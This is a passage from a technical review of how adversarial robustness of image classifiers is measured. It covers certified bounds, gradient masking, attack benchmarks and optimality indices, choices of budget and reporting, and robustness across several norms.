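Convex relaxation is one way to get such a proof. It replaces each ReLU unit with a range between two straight lines, so that nobody has to consider the on and off cases separately. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Weng and colleagues use

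u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

In the two-pixel example, both units have inputs between −2r and 2r, so the upper line is z/2 + r. Adding the upper lines for the two units gives

(a + b)/2 + r + (a − b)/2 + r = a + 2r

This is at most 3r. No error is possible while 3r is below 0.1, which certifies a radius of 0.033. The certified radius is smaller than the true minimum of 0.05 because the straight lines allow combinations of outputs that no real input produces.

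Now suppose an attacker starts at a = −0.01 and b = 0.03. Only the first unit is on there, so the gradient points towards raising both pixels equally. The search reaches the boundary at a = 0.03 and b = 0.07, and a simple attack would stop. Together, the two methods give

0.033 ≤ minimal ℓ∞ distortion ≤ 0.07

The upper bound is 2.1 times the lower bound. A better attack could continue along the boundary to a = b = 0.05, and splitting the units into their four cases would raise the lower bound to the same value.

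Brackets measured on real networks have ranged from narrower than this to more than twice as wide. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact minimum, but their method ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares certified radii with PGD's distances on ten MNIST images. For ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's distance. For networks trained to be easy to certify, the factor was below 1.5.

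The other main method, randomised smoothing, works with networks of any size. The model classifies many copies of the image with random Gaussian noise added, and its answer is the most common class. Suppose the correct class wins on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. By a result that Cohen and others published in 2019, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

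σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of the normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 90% and 0.58 for p = 99%. The formula assumes the worst case, a straight boundary at exactly the radius it gives.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so researchers estimate it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Mangal and colleagues note that sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically test on 1% of ImageNet's validation images. The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network, so it and an attack's distance give lower and upper bounds on the same minimum only if the attack targeted that vote.

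These measured brackets come from small networks tested in 2018 and 2019, and they don't show how wide the bracket is for today's most robust models. Tjeng and colleagues did narrow the worst-case error of a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units to between 77.29% and 77.60% at 8/255, but that network already misclassified 72.93% of unaltered images. According to Mangal and colleagues, complete methods, which always reach an answer given enough time, have difficulty scaling to modern networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes a choice between approximate bounds and complete verification, which takes more computation. For large models, the distance found by an attack is therefore usually published without a comparably tight lower bound.

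### How gradient masking inflates distances

The linear model in the previous section had 150,528 coordinates and a boundary 1.29 away in ℓ2. If its developer rounds the score to the nearest whole number, the boundary hardly moves, but the score becomes flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. An attacker who can only try random directions would typically find no error within the valid pixel range, and the model would look completely robust. An attacker who leaves out the rounding when computing the gradient would find an error at about the original distance.

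Papernot and others, who developed defensive distillation, reported in 2015 that it raised the average minimum number of input features an attacker had to change by about 800% on one network. Carlini and Wagner measured the same kind of distance with their ℓ0 attack and found increases of only 19% on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. Each team trained its own networks, so the comparison is rough, but most of the reported gain seems to have come from the older attack's failure to find closer adversarial examples.

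Many other defences have failed in this way or for related reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* states that other researchers quickly show that most proposed defences are incorrect. Carlini and colleagues report that over half of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, had already been broken.

One way to check an attack is to remove the limit on distance. A working attack should then always succeed, so any failure suggests a fault in the code or an attack that doesn't suit the model. Cinà and colleagues record this success rate for every attack they test. But a poor attack may also pass this check by finding an error far from the original input.

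*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a stricter check, in which the researcher modifies the model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget, then sees whether the attack finds it. An attack that fails this test probably overestimates the original model's robustness too. The attack may still be too weak even if it passes.

### AttackBench and the Attack Optimality Index

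Cinà and colleagues compare attacks with one another on models too large for exact solvers. Their benchmark, AttackBench, tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark records the closest adversarial example found at any point in the run, because many implementations return only the last one.

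For each image, the smallest distance that any of the attacks found becomes the reference. These distances give a best-known robustness curve for the model, and the benchmark scores each attack by how near its own curve comes. Cinà and colleagues call the score local optimality, while Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index:

index = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

- ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unaltered images.
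- ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero.
- A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀.
- A* is the area under the best-known curve.

An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that finds no errors below ε₀ scores 0. Suppose the best known distances for the five images in the first section are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, and an attack finds 0, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. Then ρ(0) · ε₀ is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Each area is the average distance, with any distance above 1.5 counted as 1.5, so A* is 0.6 and A is 0.68. The index is (1.2 − 0.68)/(1.2 − 0.6), or about 0.87.

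The attack's poor result on the last image didn't lower its score, because the index ignores everything beyond ε₀. A single very robust image can also raise every attack's score. If the best-known distance for the last image were 10 instead of 1.5, and the attack found nothing closer, the index would rise to 0.99 even if the attack's other distances stayed the same. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that an attack's distances are within 1% of the best known.

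These were the two best attacks for each norm, on average across the CIFAR-10 models. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, and PDPGD is a primal-dual attack with a proximal step.

| Norm | Best attack | Index | Second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | APGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | APGD, untargeted | 97.5% |

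On ImageNet, the same attacks led in ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while APGD narrowly beat PDPGD in ℓ1. APGD is designed for a fixed budget, so Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. Its results show that, with such a search, a fixed-budget attack can measure minimal distortion about as well as an attack built for that purpose.

No attack scored 100%, so combining several gives smaller distances than any one of them. Scionis and colleagues use this to build their ensembles. Carlini and Wagner's attack didn't make the top five in any norm, but Cinà and colleagues had to cut its usual search drastically to stay within the limit of 2,000 passes.

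An attack's implementation mattered as much as its algorithm. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored about 26%. The library version used five random starts per budget and ran out of passes before reaching the smaller budgets. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, one library's APGD scored 97% and the original scored 39.1%. The two used different loss functions by default. A large distance reported "under APGD" may therefore be the result of a default setting.

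The index can't detect an error that every attack misses, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the reference as the best-known performance. A new attack can lower the reference distance, which reduces the scores of older attacks. All the attacks in AttackBench follow gradients, so they may share the failures that Carlini and colleagues found, where descent moves away from the nearest error. Masked gradients could also cause many of them to fail at once. If no attack found an error closer than 0.07 in the two-pixel example, 0.07 would become the reference for that image, although the true minimum is 0.05.

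## Reporting distortion: single budgets, averages and robustness curves

Even when an attack finds the true minimum for every input, researchers can use the results to rank two models in either order. Suppose these are the exact minimal distortions for five inputs:

| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
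| B | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.6 |

At a budget of 0.5, B's robust accuracy is 100% and A's is 60%. At 0.8, A's is still 60%, but B's has fallen to 0%. The two robustness curves cross at 0.6. Someone who tests only at 0.5 will recommend B, while someone who tests at 0.8 or compares the means will recommend A.

### Rankings at a single budget

Risse and colleagues found similar reversals among small CIFAR-10 networks. These are the robust accuracies for four training methods at three ℓ∞ budgets:

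| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training plus a penalty for boundaries close to the data | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| A similar penalty covering several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranked first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use budgets throughout this range, so an author could have justified reporting any one of the three columns.

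Testing at a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite sets of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in one set and worse at every budget in the other. Their proof places points at staggered distances from two thresholds on a line, so the classifiers lose accuracy alternately as the budget grows. They also checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget.

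Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences changed with the budget and with the number of attack steps. They therefore plot a second curve, of accuracy against the number of steps or queries. They call a defence that takes 100 steps to break more resistant than one that takes 10, even if accuracy falls to zero in both cases. This curve measures the attacker's effort. An attack used to measure distance should run until further steps no longer help.

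### Area, mean and median

The area under a robustness curve combines the results at every budget into one number. With n inputs, each input adds 1/n to the curve's height until the budget reaches its minimal distortion dᵢ, and nothing after that. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1/n and length dᵢ, so

area under the full curve = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n = mean distance

For model A, the area is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70, which is its mean.

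The two are equal only if the area covers the whole curve. If the plot stops at a budget of 0.8, A's area is 0.58 and B's is 0.62, so B leads. A leads only if the plot extends beyond about 0.87.

The median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls past 50%, and it is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. If A's last distance were 11 instead of 1.1, its mean would rise to 2.68 but its median would stay at 0.9. However, the median would also stay at 0.9 if A misclassified inputs 1 and 2 without any perturbation.

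A developer can raise a mean by improving only the easy inputs. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows this for certified radii in randomised smoothing, where the radius grows fastest as p, the share of noisy copies that the model classifies correctly, approaches 1. With a noise level of 1, raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0% to 76%. When Sun and colleagues concentrated training on easy images, partly by discarding hard ones, they reached the best average radius reported for CIFAR-10 at the time.

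The extreme case is a model that gives every image the same answer. If there are two equally common classes, it is right on half the images, and no perturbation can change its answer. With 200 noisy copies per image, its average certified radius is 0.913, slightly higher than the 0.909 of a model that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The constant model's mean minimal distortion is undefined, because the images it classifies correctly have no adversarial examples.

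### What to do with failures and errors

When an attack fails on an input, there is no distance to average. Suppose an attack on model A fails on inputs 4 and 5. If the researcher leaves them out, A's mean falls to 0.47, well below B's, even though A resisted the attack on both. The attack also looks better than it is, because its average covers only the inputs that were easy to attack.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting distances rather than success rates for attacks without a bound, since such attacks should always succeed. The paper also allows researchers to count every distance above a stated threshold as a failure. Another option is to treat each failure as an infinite distance and report the median, which for A is still 0.9. This works as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the inputs.

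Inputs that the model already gets wrong cause the opposite problem. Suppose A now misclassifies inputs 1 and 2 without any perturbation. If the researcher counts them as zero, A's mean falls from 0.70 to 0.60, just below B's. If the researcher leaves them out, A's mean rises to 1.00, and A appears more robust than before even though it makes more mistakes.

Counting errors as zero matches the definition of the robustness curve, but it makes the area under the curve depend on accuracy as well as robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* therefore warns against using the area to compare models with different accuracy on unaltered images. Dividing the area by that accuracy gives the mean over correctly classified inputs, but this is the 1.00 that favored A by leaving out its mistakes. One can compare two models on the images that both classify correctly, as long as one also reports their accuracies.

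### Distances that don't belong in the same average

An untargeted distance is the distance to the nearest error in any wrong class, while a targeted distance is the distance to the nearest error in a chosen one. If the nearest errors in three wrong classes are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 away, an untargeted attack should find 0.5, while attacks that target a random wrong class should average 1.0. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, Carlini and Wagner's average ℓ2 distance was about twice as large for a random wrong class as for the easiest one. A paper that compared one model's untargeted distance with another's targeted distance could therefore report a twofold gain in robustness when the two models were equally robust.

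Distances for different image sizes are also hard to compare. Copying each pixel into a block of four doubles every ℓ2 distance without changing the picture. Dividing by the square root of the number of coordinates, as Szegedy and colleagues did, corrects for this but not for differences between the data sets. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images of different classes:

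| Data set | Image size | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | An ℓ2 distance of 0.5 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 0.88 | 3.03 | 17% |
| German traffic signs | 32 × 32, colour | 0.07 | 0.90 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 0.27 | 3.61 | 14% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 0.27 | 5.24 | 10% |

The traffic signs and the CIFAR-10 photographs have the same number of pixels, but the closest pair of traffic signs is about four times closer together than the closest pair of photographs. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, common for MNIST, would let an attacker turn some traffic signs into others. The smallest distance also depends on how many images the researcher compares, and the Tiny ImageNet figure comes from nearly ten times as many images as the other figures.

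### Choosing attacks for a whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose replacing single-budget tests with robustness curves from several minimal-distortion attacks. They tested 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with 1,000 images per defence and norm. They ran seven attacks, with extra runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. As in AttackBench, the reference for each image is the smallest distance that any run finds.

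Running the whole pool is expensive, so they look for a cheaper combination that comes close to it. They measure cost in queries, where each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes whichever change looks best at the time:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider adding an attack or giving one more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 per run.
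3. For each possible change, calculate the gain in the Attack Optimality Index, averaged over 17 of the defences, and divide it by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the combination reaches its query limit or no change helps.

For example, suppose 200 more queries for one attack would raise the index by 0.01, and 1,000 more for another would raise it by 0.03. The gains per query are 0.00005 and 0.00003, so the procedure selects the 200 queries for the first attack.

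It never takes back queries it has assigned, so it may miss the best combination. But the combination for 4,000 queries per image is part of the combinations for 8,000 and 12,000, so a user can start with the 4,000-query test and extend it later. With 4,000 queries in ℓ0, σ-zero gets 3,200. In ℓ∞, APGDmin, an attack that Scionis and colleagues designed for the study, gets 3,200 and FMN gets the remaining 800.

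APGDmin turns AutoAttack's version of PGD into a minimal-distortion attack for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It sets and adjusts the radius for each image much as FMN does, so one run replaces a series of fixed-budget attacks at different radii. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius. At set points in the run, the attack also halves the step size and restarts from the closest adversarial example found so far.

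### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the combinations on the 13 defences that they had not used to choose them. To get a curve from AutoAttack, they ran it at ten budgets for each defence and joined the points with straight lines. With 12,000 queries, the results were:

| Norm | Defences with an equal or better index over the whole curve | Defences with equal or lower robust accuracy at the usual budget | Average difference in robust accuracy at that budget |
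|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, where it left models with lower robust accuracy than the new combination did. The new combination's clearest gain was in ℓ2. On one ImageNet model at a budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination.

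The comparison over whole curves favours the new combinations, because the index measures closeness to distances found by the same pool of attacks. Robust accuracy at a stated budget doesn't depend on the pool. AutoAttack also used fewer queries for each single-budget test, at most about 7,000 per image on these 13 defences, but the 4,000-query combination already matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget on all 13.

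### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking as the budget changed. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. Some of this movement may matter little, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unperturbed images, and at very large ones nearly every defence scores close to zero.

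Other reversals in ranking are harder to dismiss. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one defence trained for ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. But the curves cross at a larger budget, and the second defence has a slightly larger area under its curve.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary model that combines the best results in the pool. For each image, they take the largest of the distances measured on the different defences. The curve for those distances is the defence frontier, and

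Defense Optimality Index = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

Both areas cover budgets from zero to the one at which the frontier reaches zero. No model in the pool has a larger distance than the frontier on any image, so this range covers every model's full curve. The index therefore equals the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's, and within one norm it ranks the defences in the same order as their mean distances.

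The larger of model A's and model B's distances on each of the five inputs is 0.55, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 0.83. A's index is 0.70/0.83, or 84%, and B's is 0.62/0.83, or 75%. Adding a third model with a distance of 2 on every input lowers A's index to 35% and B's to 31%, although neither model has changed.

Adding a model to the pool changes the scores but not the order of the existing models, while changing the range of budgets can change the order too. If both areas stop at 0.8, for example, A scores 82% and B 87%. A ranking without a reference budget therefore still depends on which range of budgets is chosen, and it gives equal weight to every budget in that range.

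On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the defence with the highest index, 87.7%, ranked third at a budget of 8/255. It was 1.2 percentage points behind the leader, or 12 images out of 1,000, so its exact place at that budget is uncertain. The index barely depended on the number of queries. For six of the eight combinations of data set and norm, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could get a high index without being robust. It would also raise the frontier and lower the scores of the other defences. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't reliably evaluate such defences. They also say that an area doesn't show whether a model is robust to small perturbations or to large ones, and that users should consider which sizes matter to them.

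### When a single budget is the right test

Supporters of a fixed budget can reply that a deployed system faces a particular attacker. If that attacker can't exceed 0.5, B is the better choice and A's advantage at 0.8 is irrelevant, though it would still increase the area under A's robustness curve. A claim about a budget is also easier to refute than one about a mean, because finding a closer adversarial example for one image lowers the mean only slightly.

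*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds that an attack must respect the defence's stated limits. If a defence claims to resist ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example at 1.6 may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

This reply depends on knowing what the attacker can do. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, notes that in many security settings an attacker does not need to keep the change small. If the attacker does face a limit but its size is unknown, one can weight the accuracy at each budget by how likely that budget is. If budgets of 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely, A's expected accuracy is 60% and B's is 50%. If 0.5 is three times as likely as 0.8, A's is still 60% but B's is 75%.

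Which model is better also depends on the accuracy an application needs. If a system is useful only while it classifies at least 80% of inputs correctly, A is usable for budgets below 0.3 and B for budgets below 0.6. If 50% is enough, A is usable up to 0.9 and B still only up to 0.6. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) builds a score on this idea. Among four CIFAR models, the ordinary one scored best when the application needed more than about 95% accuracy. As the requirement fell, the best scores went to models trained against increasingly large perturbations.

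A robustness curve leaves the choice of budget to the reader, and Risse and colleagues say that researchers still need a way to judge whether a perturbation is small or large.

### What a complete report contains

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a long checklist for testing defences and warns that a useless defence could pass all of it. Together with the problems above, it suggests that a report on distortion should include:

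- the norm, the pixel scale, whether the attack is targeted, and the reason for any budget that the claim relies on;
- the model's accuracy on unaltered images, the number of test images, and how the averages treat inputs that the model already gets wrong;
- the robustness curve, extended until robust accuracy reaches zero, with the claimed budget marked;
- the mean and median distances, the number of failed attacks, and how the averages treat them;
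- the attacks, their settings and their number of steps, with evidence that doubling the steps doesn't find closer errors;
- the distances between images of different classes, so that readers can judge the scale.

When researchers run several attacks, they should take the smallest distance for each image before averaging. Suppose one attack finds distances of 0.2 and 1.0 on two images, and another finds 0.9 and 0.3. Each attack averages 0.6, but the smallest distances average 0.25.

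Publishing the distance for every image would let readers calculate any of these summaries themselves.

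## How the choice of distance changes the verdict on a model

A full list of distances describes a model under only one norm, and the same model may look much weaker under another. An early test case was Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped that limit and looked for perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm instead.

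### An ℓ∞-trained network under an ℓ1 attack

Their elastic-net attack, EAD, adds an ℓ1 term to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The squared ℓ2 term barely penalizes tiny changes, so faint changes remain in many pixels. Because the ℓ1 term penalizes every unit of change equally, it pushes the less useful changes to exactly zero.

Sharma and Chen took 1,000 test images and built adversarial examples on three undefended networks with the same architecture as the defended one. They then counted how many also fooled the defended network. These are some of their untargeted results, with distortions averaged over the successful examples:

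| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

The ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.3, for a total ℓ1 distortion of 235. Under Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack within that limit, the network still classified about 89% of images correctly. EAD fooled it on 94.5% of images with about a seventh of that ℓ1 distortion.

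This doesn't refute the original claim, because a typical EAD example changes at least one pixel by nearly its full range. The changes aren't small in ℓ2 either, since their average length of 4.19 is greater than the 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's images look cleaner than PGD's at a similar ℓ∞ size. They base this on example pictures and on EAD's lower ℓ1 and ℓ2 figures.

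Raising the ℓ∞ limit during training didn't solve the problem. Retraining the network with ε = 0.4 or more reduced its accuracy to 10% or 11% on both altered and unaltered images, about what it would score by giving every image the same answer.

### Why robustness in one norm can rule out another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some tasks no classifier can resist both kinds of change. Their example task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₀, usually equals y. Each of d weak features is random, with mean η·y and standard deviation 1. Because η is tiny, the weak features are informative only when a classifier combines many of them.

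With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a classifier could use the sign of x₀ alone. An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 moves x₀ by at most 0.04, but an ℓ1 change of 2 made entirely in x₀ turns +1 into −1.

Another classifier could use the sign of the sum of the weak features. For class +1, the sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time. An ℓ1 change of 2 shifts the sum by at most 2. Lowering every feature by 0.04, which is an ℓ∞ change of 0.04, reduces the average sum by 400 to −200 and makes the classifier wrong about 98% of the time.

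Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. Suppose one attacker lowers every weak feature of a class +1 input by 0.04, while another flips the sign of x₀ in a class −1 input. In both cases, x₀ is usually +1 and the weak features average −0.02. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution but belong to different classes, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attacks, a classifier's error rate is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

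Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict for simple data distributions, between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to small shifts of the image. They caution that results on such distributions may not show what is possible on real data.

The norm also affects how much theory can guarantee about the existence of adversarial examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, they show that a random image of the class is either already misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

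1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if its images are spread evenly over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%, whatever the number of pixels. The same formula applies to ℓ∞, but at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the cube, which makes U very large and weakens the guarantee in every norm. ℓ∞ attacks can still succeed when the ℓ∞ guarantee is weak, as the results for ordinary models show.

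### Training against several norms

For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh generate one adversarial example per type of attack. Their "max" strategy trains on the example with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, models trained with "max" usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained and tested against a single attack.

Training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together on MNIST went much worse. The network seemed robust to all three norms under gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that use no gradients. The way it had learned to resist ℓ∞ changes masked the gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

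Rounding pixels to black or white undoes small ℓ∞ changes on MNIST and leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. The attacker can still alter the digit by pushing a few pixels past the halfway point. The missing gradient did not affect Sharma and Chen's method because they computed gradients only on undefended networks.

An attacker can also combine types of change. Suppose a full ℓ∞ perturbation lowers a linear model's score by 4 and a full ℓ1 perturbation lowers it by 6. Half of each lowers it by 5, so mixing gains nothing over the better of the two. Tramèr and Boneh found much the same for their CIFAR-10 networks, but mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts made a stronger attack than either alone.

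Later work usually reports union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. *S2O* notes that this can't exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm. Union accuracy can also be much lower than that. If a model is tested on ten images and survives ℓ∞ attacks on images 1 to 6 and ℓ2 attacks on images 5 to 10, its accuracy is 60% for each norm, but its union accuracy is 20%. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results, which would be 60% here, so figures with the same name may not be comparable.

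The choice of budgets matters too. *S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets:

| Set | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Second | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |

Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43. Every ℓ∞ perturbation in the first set is therefore also within the ℓ2 budget. A perfect ℓ2 attack would make the ℓ∞ test redundant, so a claim of robustness to three norms can amount to robustness to two. In the second set, the largest ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the ℓ∞ test can find some errors that the ℓ2 test can't.

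Union accuracy remains low in 2026. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each input. It reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. Multi Steepest Descent, a baseline from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), scores 15.21% and 35.84%, about three and four points lower. Robust CurveMoE's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 images was 73.58%, so it lost nearly half of its correct answers when the attacker could choose the norm.

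Researchers are also looking for ways to train with less computation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm at random for each small batch of images, so it doesn't have to run every attack on every image.

Training against one attack can raise or lower a model's robustness to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured these effects for 21 attacks, starting from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model. Training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change an image's appearance without an ℓp limit, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the effects were a net loss of robustness.

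### What an ℓ1 budget leaves open

Even one norm can cover very different changes. An ℓ1 budget of 4 allows an attacker to change four coordinates by their full range or 510 coordinates by about 2/255. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much ℓ1 attacks depend on the large changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget B and added a cap c on each coordinate:

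‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, |δᵢ| ≤ c, with valid pixel values

After each step, the attack moves the perturbation to the closest one that meets all three conditions. It reduces every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and lowers anything still above the cap to the cap. It searches for the λ that brings the total within the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.5 and a cap of 0.25, the changes (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) become (0.25, 0.225, 0.025) at λ = 0.075.

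They ran three attacks on six combinations of data set and ordinary model, for a total of 18 settings. Two of the attacks, APGD and SLIDE, use a fixed budget. SLIDE is an ℓ1 attack from Tramèr and Boneh's paper that changes the coordinates with the largest gradients. The third attack is the ℓ1 version of FMN. The caps ranged from 64/255 down to 2/255, and for each setting they chose the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

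In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough. The median share of success retained was 97%, but the selection rule guaranteed at least 95%, so the more informative result is how tight the caps were. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%. To measure how widely the changes were spread, they used

effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

This is 1 if one coordinate changes and 4 if four coordinates change equally. Its median nearly tripled.

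The results for adversarially trained models varied more. These are APGD's results on some of the models, with a budget of 4 for the CIFAR data sets and 20 for ImageNet:

| Data set and model | Tightest cap chosen | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
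| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | 32/255 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against several norms (MSD) | 64/255 | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ | none | 20.8% | – |

A likely explanation is that an ordinary model fails under small changes to many coordinates as well as large changes to a few, so the attacker loses little by spreading the change out. A model trained against ℓ∞ changes resists the small ones, so the attacker has to rely on large changes to a few coordinates. An ℓ1 success rate alone would not show this difference.

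SLIDE is an exception to the pattern on the ℓ∞-trained ImageNet model, where its success rate did not fall at a cap of 4/255. But that rate was only 6.0%, compared with 20.8% for APGD, so SLIDE probably found only the easiest errors.

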